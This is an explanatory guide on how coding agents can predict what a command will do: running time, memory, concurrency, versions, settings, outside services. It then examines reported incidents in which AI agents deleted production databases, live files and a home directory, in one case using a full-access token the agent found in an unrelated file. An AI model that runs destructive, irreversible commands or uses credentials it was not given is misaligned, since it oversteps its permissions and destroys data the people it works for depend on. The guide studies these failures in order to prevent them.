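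An agent about to run a program also needs to know whether its own input will make the program run forever. On short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition under which this happens 87% of the time, or 77% when the condition involved products or squares. Most of the wrong answers in the harder set left out a check before the loop or covered only some of the inputs that make the program run forever. All these programs came from a competition, and someone trying to mislead a model could probably cause more errors.

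### Running time and memory

For most commands, the open question is how long they take and how much memory they need. These two lines of Python pair every line of a file with every other:

```
rows = open(path).readlines()
pairs = [(a, b) for a in rows for b in rows]
```

If a program stores every pair of lines in a file, n lines produce n² pairs. At roughly 64 bytes a pair, a file of 1,000 lines needs about 64 MB and a file of 100,000 lines needs about 640 GB. Running `wc -l` on the file gives n, which is enough to tell whether the program will fit in memory. Running time is harder to predict this way because it also depends on the hardware and on what else the machine is doing. The warning signs are a loop over data of unknown size, especially a nested loop, and a loop that ends only when something outside it changes.

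A measurement of a similar run is better evidence than a description of the job. In *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues, 2026), three language models estimated how long machine-learning jobs would take from their settings alone. On 16 text-generation settings, two open models underestimated the time by an average of 90% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 99% (Qwen3.5-9B). An estimate that is 99% too low puts a 1.2-second call at 12 milliseconds. Claude Opus 5.5 came far closer, but its average error was 4.5 times that of a random forest, a standard statistical method, fitted to measurements of 32 settings.

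That comparison favours the random forest, because the 16 settings were new combinations of values from its training data, on the same type of GPU. When predicting the timing of custom training loops, Claude had the lowest percentage error of any method without being given any examples. Giving Claude five measured examples cut its error by 65% on one kind of training run but increased it on the custom loops. No method could have been exact, since repeated launches of the same text-generation job typically varied by about 3% and in a few cases by up to 20%.

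A model trained to predict memory use can rank programs correctly and still be wrong about how much memory each one needs. *Regression Language Models for Code* (Akhauri, Song et al., 2025) describes a model with 300 million parameters that predicts memory use directly from code. On programs written for coding competitions, its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the true ranking. In another collection, the average correlation across 24 programming languages was above 0.5. A ranking is enough to choose which of two programs uses less memory, but it doesn't show whether either fits in 8 GB, because a model whose every estimate is ten times too low still ranks them perfectly.

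### The order of events

These two lines add one to a number in a file:

```
n=$(cat jobs)
echo $((n + 1)) > jobs
```

If two copies of the script run one after the other and the file starts at 5, it ends at 7. If both copies read the file before either writes, both write 6 and one job goes uncounted. Treating each line as a single step, the two copies can interleave in six ways, and four of them lose a count. With m steps in each program, the number of possible orders is:

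(2m)! / (m! × m!)

Two processes that take ten steps each can interleave those steps in 184,756 ways, and the result can depend on the order. Even a script that reads a number from a file, adds 1 and writes the result back with `echo` has more steps than it appears to, because the shell empties the file before `echo` writes to it. In Bash, if a second copy of the script reads the file at that moment, it gets nothing and stores 1.

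Reading the code can show which orders concurrent operations could run in and whether a lock prevents the harmful ones. It rarely shows which order will occur, because that depends on timing. Some orders are also less likely than others, so a script may pass a thousand tests and then fail on the first busy day. Two signs of this risk are a program that reads data and later writes it back without a lock or a transaction, and a test that fails only sometimes.

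In Sultan and colleagues' study, GPT-5 failed on 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs, mostly by wrongly predicting that they could run forever. It made almost no errors on simple loops, arrays and recursion. The study didn't establish why concurrency is harder.

*Mizzle* (2026) describes another approach, a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 must formally prove that a program contains a *memory race*, where two threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. The researchers removed the final check from each test program because it could have hinted at where the race was. Such a proof shows that the threads can run in an order that causes the race, but not how often they will.

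### Versions, settings and permissions

These facts are the easiest to look up and among the easiest to overlook. This deletion has had two different effects on Windows:

```
import shutil
shutil.rmtree("mirror")
```

A Windows *junction* looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another folder, much as a symbolic link does. If `mirror` contains a junction, `rmtree` in an old version of Python follows it and deletes the files it leads to. Python's developers later made `rmtree` treat junctions like symbolic links, a change that the documentation dates to version 3.8 and that Eryk Sun (2021) confirmed in *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows*. Checking the installed version and its release notes settles whether `rmtree` will follow the junction. Predictions are prone to this kind of error when nobody has pinned the version of a tool or library, or when the manual page comes from somewhere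 other than the machine that will run the command.

Settings can change an action's target without changing its text:

```
source .env
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c 'DROP TABLE bookings'
```

When a command that drops a table takes its database address from `.env`, that file determines which database loses the table, and the permissions of the account in the address determine whether the command works. Read-only queries are enough to check this if the agent uses the same settings as the command. It can connect to the address and query the server, database name and current user. The name alone may not identify the database, because staging and production databases often have the same one. An agent should be suspicious of any destructive command whose target comes from a variable, and of any credential it found but wasn't given.

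### Outside services

A provider can change what a call does without notifying the caller. The 48-hour window that Railway added to API deletions in May 2026 made the call safer, but it also led to a new kind of misprediction. In August a customer ran commands like these:

```
railway volume delete --volume "$VOLUME_ID" --yes
railway volume list
```

In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, describes running one command that printed that a volume was deleted and a second that still listed it. After trying five routes through the command line, the API and the dashboard, meirelon concluded that deletion was broken. An automated reply from Railway explained that the volume was in its 48-hour window and would disappear afterwards, and meirelon agreed that the deletions had worked.

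This customer compared the result with the prediction, as a careful agent should, but the comparison failed because their rule for reading the result was out of date. A wrapper that checks whether the volume still exists before retrying would have made the same mistake. Repeating this deletion did no harm, but sending a second payment for the same reason would be harmful.

Reading more of an outside service's documentation helps if the documentation is current, but the service could still change afterwards. A prediction is more likely to fail when the service's reply confirms the request but not the finished result, or when the record of its past behaviour is older than the provider's latest notice of changes.

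### What incident reports can establish

Reports of agents destroying data show what happens on systems people depend on, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the deletions that go as intended. Four losses could come from 1,000 deletions or from 100 million. Some reports are also wrong about which program caused the loss. One developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had destroyed uncommitted work, then later traced the loss to a tool the developer had built, which kept resetting the directory. A commenter on Hacker News quotes the correction.

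An agent generates its explanation of an error afterwards from the conversation so far, so the explanation is not a record of its earlier reasoning. The user's question also already implies that something went wrong. In *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, The Verge advised some scepticism because part of the story came from the chatbot.

It is safer to infer an agent's assumption from its command. In the cases below, the assumption is whatever would have to be true for the command to be harmless. The cases can also be compared by what was actually true, which read or preview would have shown the difference, and how the system's design contributed.

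### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 sent Railway a single request that specified a volume by its ID. The request would have been harmless only if staging alone used the volume, or if a usable backup existed elsewhere. The volume held both the production database and the company's own backups.

The agent could have checked both facts. Railway's API returns the service that a volume belongs to, as the customer with the detached volume found in August. Wiping a volume deletes all its backups, according to the Railway documentation that Crane quotes. The Railway employee in *Postgress volume lost* said the API documentation also warned that the call was permanent.

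Three features of the system made the mistake worse. The API carried out the deletion immediately, without requiring confirmation. The token, which the agent found in an unrelated file, gave access to everything in the account. The rules against destructive commands were only text in the agent's instructions, so nothing enforced them.

Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, but concedes that the process for creating one made it easy to grant too much access. Railway's account confirms the request, the token's scope and the immediate deletion. Crane is the only source for what the agent was doing beforehand and what its instructions said.

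People also make this mistake. The customer in *Postgress volume lost* had two volumes attached at the same path, which stopped the database from starting. To resolve the conflict, they deleted one, but it was the volume with the production data. The PocketOS deletion happened eleven days later through the same API call.

### Files lost through Windows junctions

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. The agent was meant to rebuild a test copy of the project without touching the originals. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the old copy contained 614 junctions, which led back to the live files.

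The agent wrote its own Python script to remove the old mirror. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report, adds that the script was designed not to follow symbolic links. It would have been harmless if every link in the mirror had been a symbolic link. But junctions are a different kind of link, and the script went through them into the live project. In 103 seconds it deleted the following:

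7,332 files in the mirror + 48,218 live files = 55,550 files

A guard against symbolic links can easily miss junctions. A user noted years ago on Python's bug tracker that the usual test, `os.path.islink`, returns false for them. *Add isjunction methods for checking if a path is a junction* later introduced a separate test. Running it on the mirror's folders would have revealed all 614 junctions.

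The agent could have caught the error without knowing that junctions exist. If the script had first listed the files it was going to delete, the list would have had 55,550 entries, when the agent should have expected about 7,300. Checking that each file's real path was inside the mirror would also have caught the error.

The design contributed because the mirror gave a clean-up script a path to the live files and permission to delete them. The design also kept the project's Git history in the live directory, so the script deleted most of that too. Git still had a list of 7,221 file names but not their contents, and the developer evidently had no copy on another machine.

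The story's only source is a post that its author has since deleted. The technical part is plausible, because other software has made the same error. A 2022 bug report for Apache Ant, a tool for building programs, is titled *Ant doesn't detect windows junctions as symlinks*. Its example is a clean-up task, set not to follow links, in a build directory that contains a junction to the source code.

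A complaint about another company's agent also involves redirected folders. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes losing about 240 GB from folders they had moved to another drive and remapped. This is again one person's account, and it doesn't establish that the remapping caused the deletion.

### A production database used as scratch space

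Antipov (2026) relays another Reddit post, from July 2026, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database toolkit Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, Prisma can use a *shadow database*, a disposable database that it empties and rebuilds from the project's migration files, which record changes to the tables. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as the shadow database.

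The command would have been harmless if that address had pointed to a database nobody needed. Instead, Prisma reset all 22 tables, including users and reviews. Two tables disappeared entirely because the outdated migration files didn't include them.

The post doesn't make clear which mistake the agent made. It may have mistaken production for a test database, as the headline says, or it may have known which database it was using but not that Prisma empties a shadow database. Counting the users in the database at that address would have corrected the first mistake, and reading Prisma's documentation for the option would have corrected the second.

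The command's name made the error more likely. `diff` sounds like a read-only query, and this command is normally a preview, so a cautious agent might run it to avoid damage. Prisma also accepted a database full of data as a disposable one, and the agent's login had permission to drop tables. With a read-only login, the command would have failed with an error instead of deleting data. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources.

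### Steps that set up the next one

In July 2025 a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, reported losing files on Windows after the agent tried to create a folder and move files into it. By the user's own analysis, the folder was never created and the agent carried on as if it had been. The Unix equivalent of the danger is easy to reproduce:

```
mkdir archive
mv a.txt archive
mv b.txt archive
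```

If there is no directory called `archive`, `mv a.txt archive` renames `a.txt` to `archive`, and `mv b.txt archive` then replaces that file with `b.txt`. Both commands report success, but the contents of `a.txt` are lost. The agent's prediction depended on the directory existing, and listing the parent directory would have shown that it didn't. The design problem is that a move command treats a missing destination as a new file name. On Unix, writing `archive/` instead of `archive` makes the command fail and leaves the original file in place.

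A loss in August 2026 also came from a value left over from an earlier step. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Sebastien Guillemot had asked for a script to delete temporary files left by his agents. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete important directories, including his home directory. The safeguard correctly detected the danger, but the test's own cleanup step then reused the variable name, which still held the home directory's path, and deleted the directory.

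The clean-up step was harmless only if the variable held the path of a temporary folder. Printing the variable just before the deletion would have shown that it held the home directory. The test also used a real directory's path when a made-up one would have worked, and it had permission to delete that directory. Guillemot had no daily backup but recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other records. Tom's Hardware suggests that an automatic switch to an older model contributed, but nobody has repeated the test with the newer model.

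### Dependability by type of effect

An agent can use the table below to decide where a prediction needs support from a read, a rehearsal or a limit on damage. The ratings are judgements based on the measurements and incidents in this and earlier sections. They assume the agent has the source code where it exists.

| Type of effect | What the agent must know | How dependable prediction is |
|---|---|---|
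| Local pure computation, which only returns a value | Code, inputs and language version | High for short programs, lower for long ones and for heavy string handling. Running it is usually safe and gives the exact answer |
| File changes | Real paths, links, mounts, permissions and tool versions | High after the agent has read these facts or previewed the changes, low from the command's text alone |
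| Database changes | Which database the address leads to, linked records, triggers and locks | High inside a database that can rehearse the change and roll it back, low for other programs that use the data |
| Remote calls | The provider's current rules, the state of the target and the reach of the credential | Moderate where current documentation states the effect, low where it is silent. Often impossible to rehearse |
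| Timing and memory | Size of the input, hardware and current load | Good if similar runs have been measured, poor from a description alone |
| Concurrency | Every program that uses the data, and the locks between them | Moderate for which outcomes are possible, low for which one will happen |
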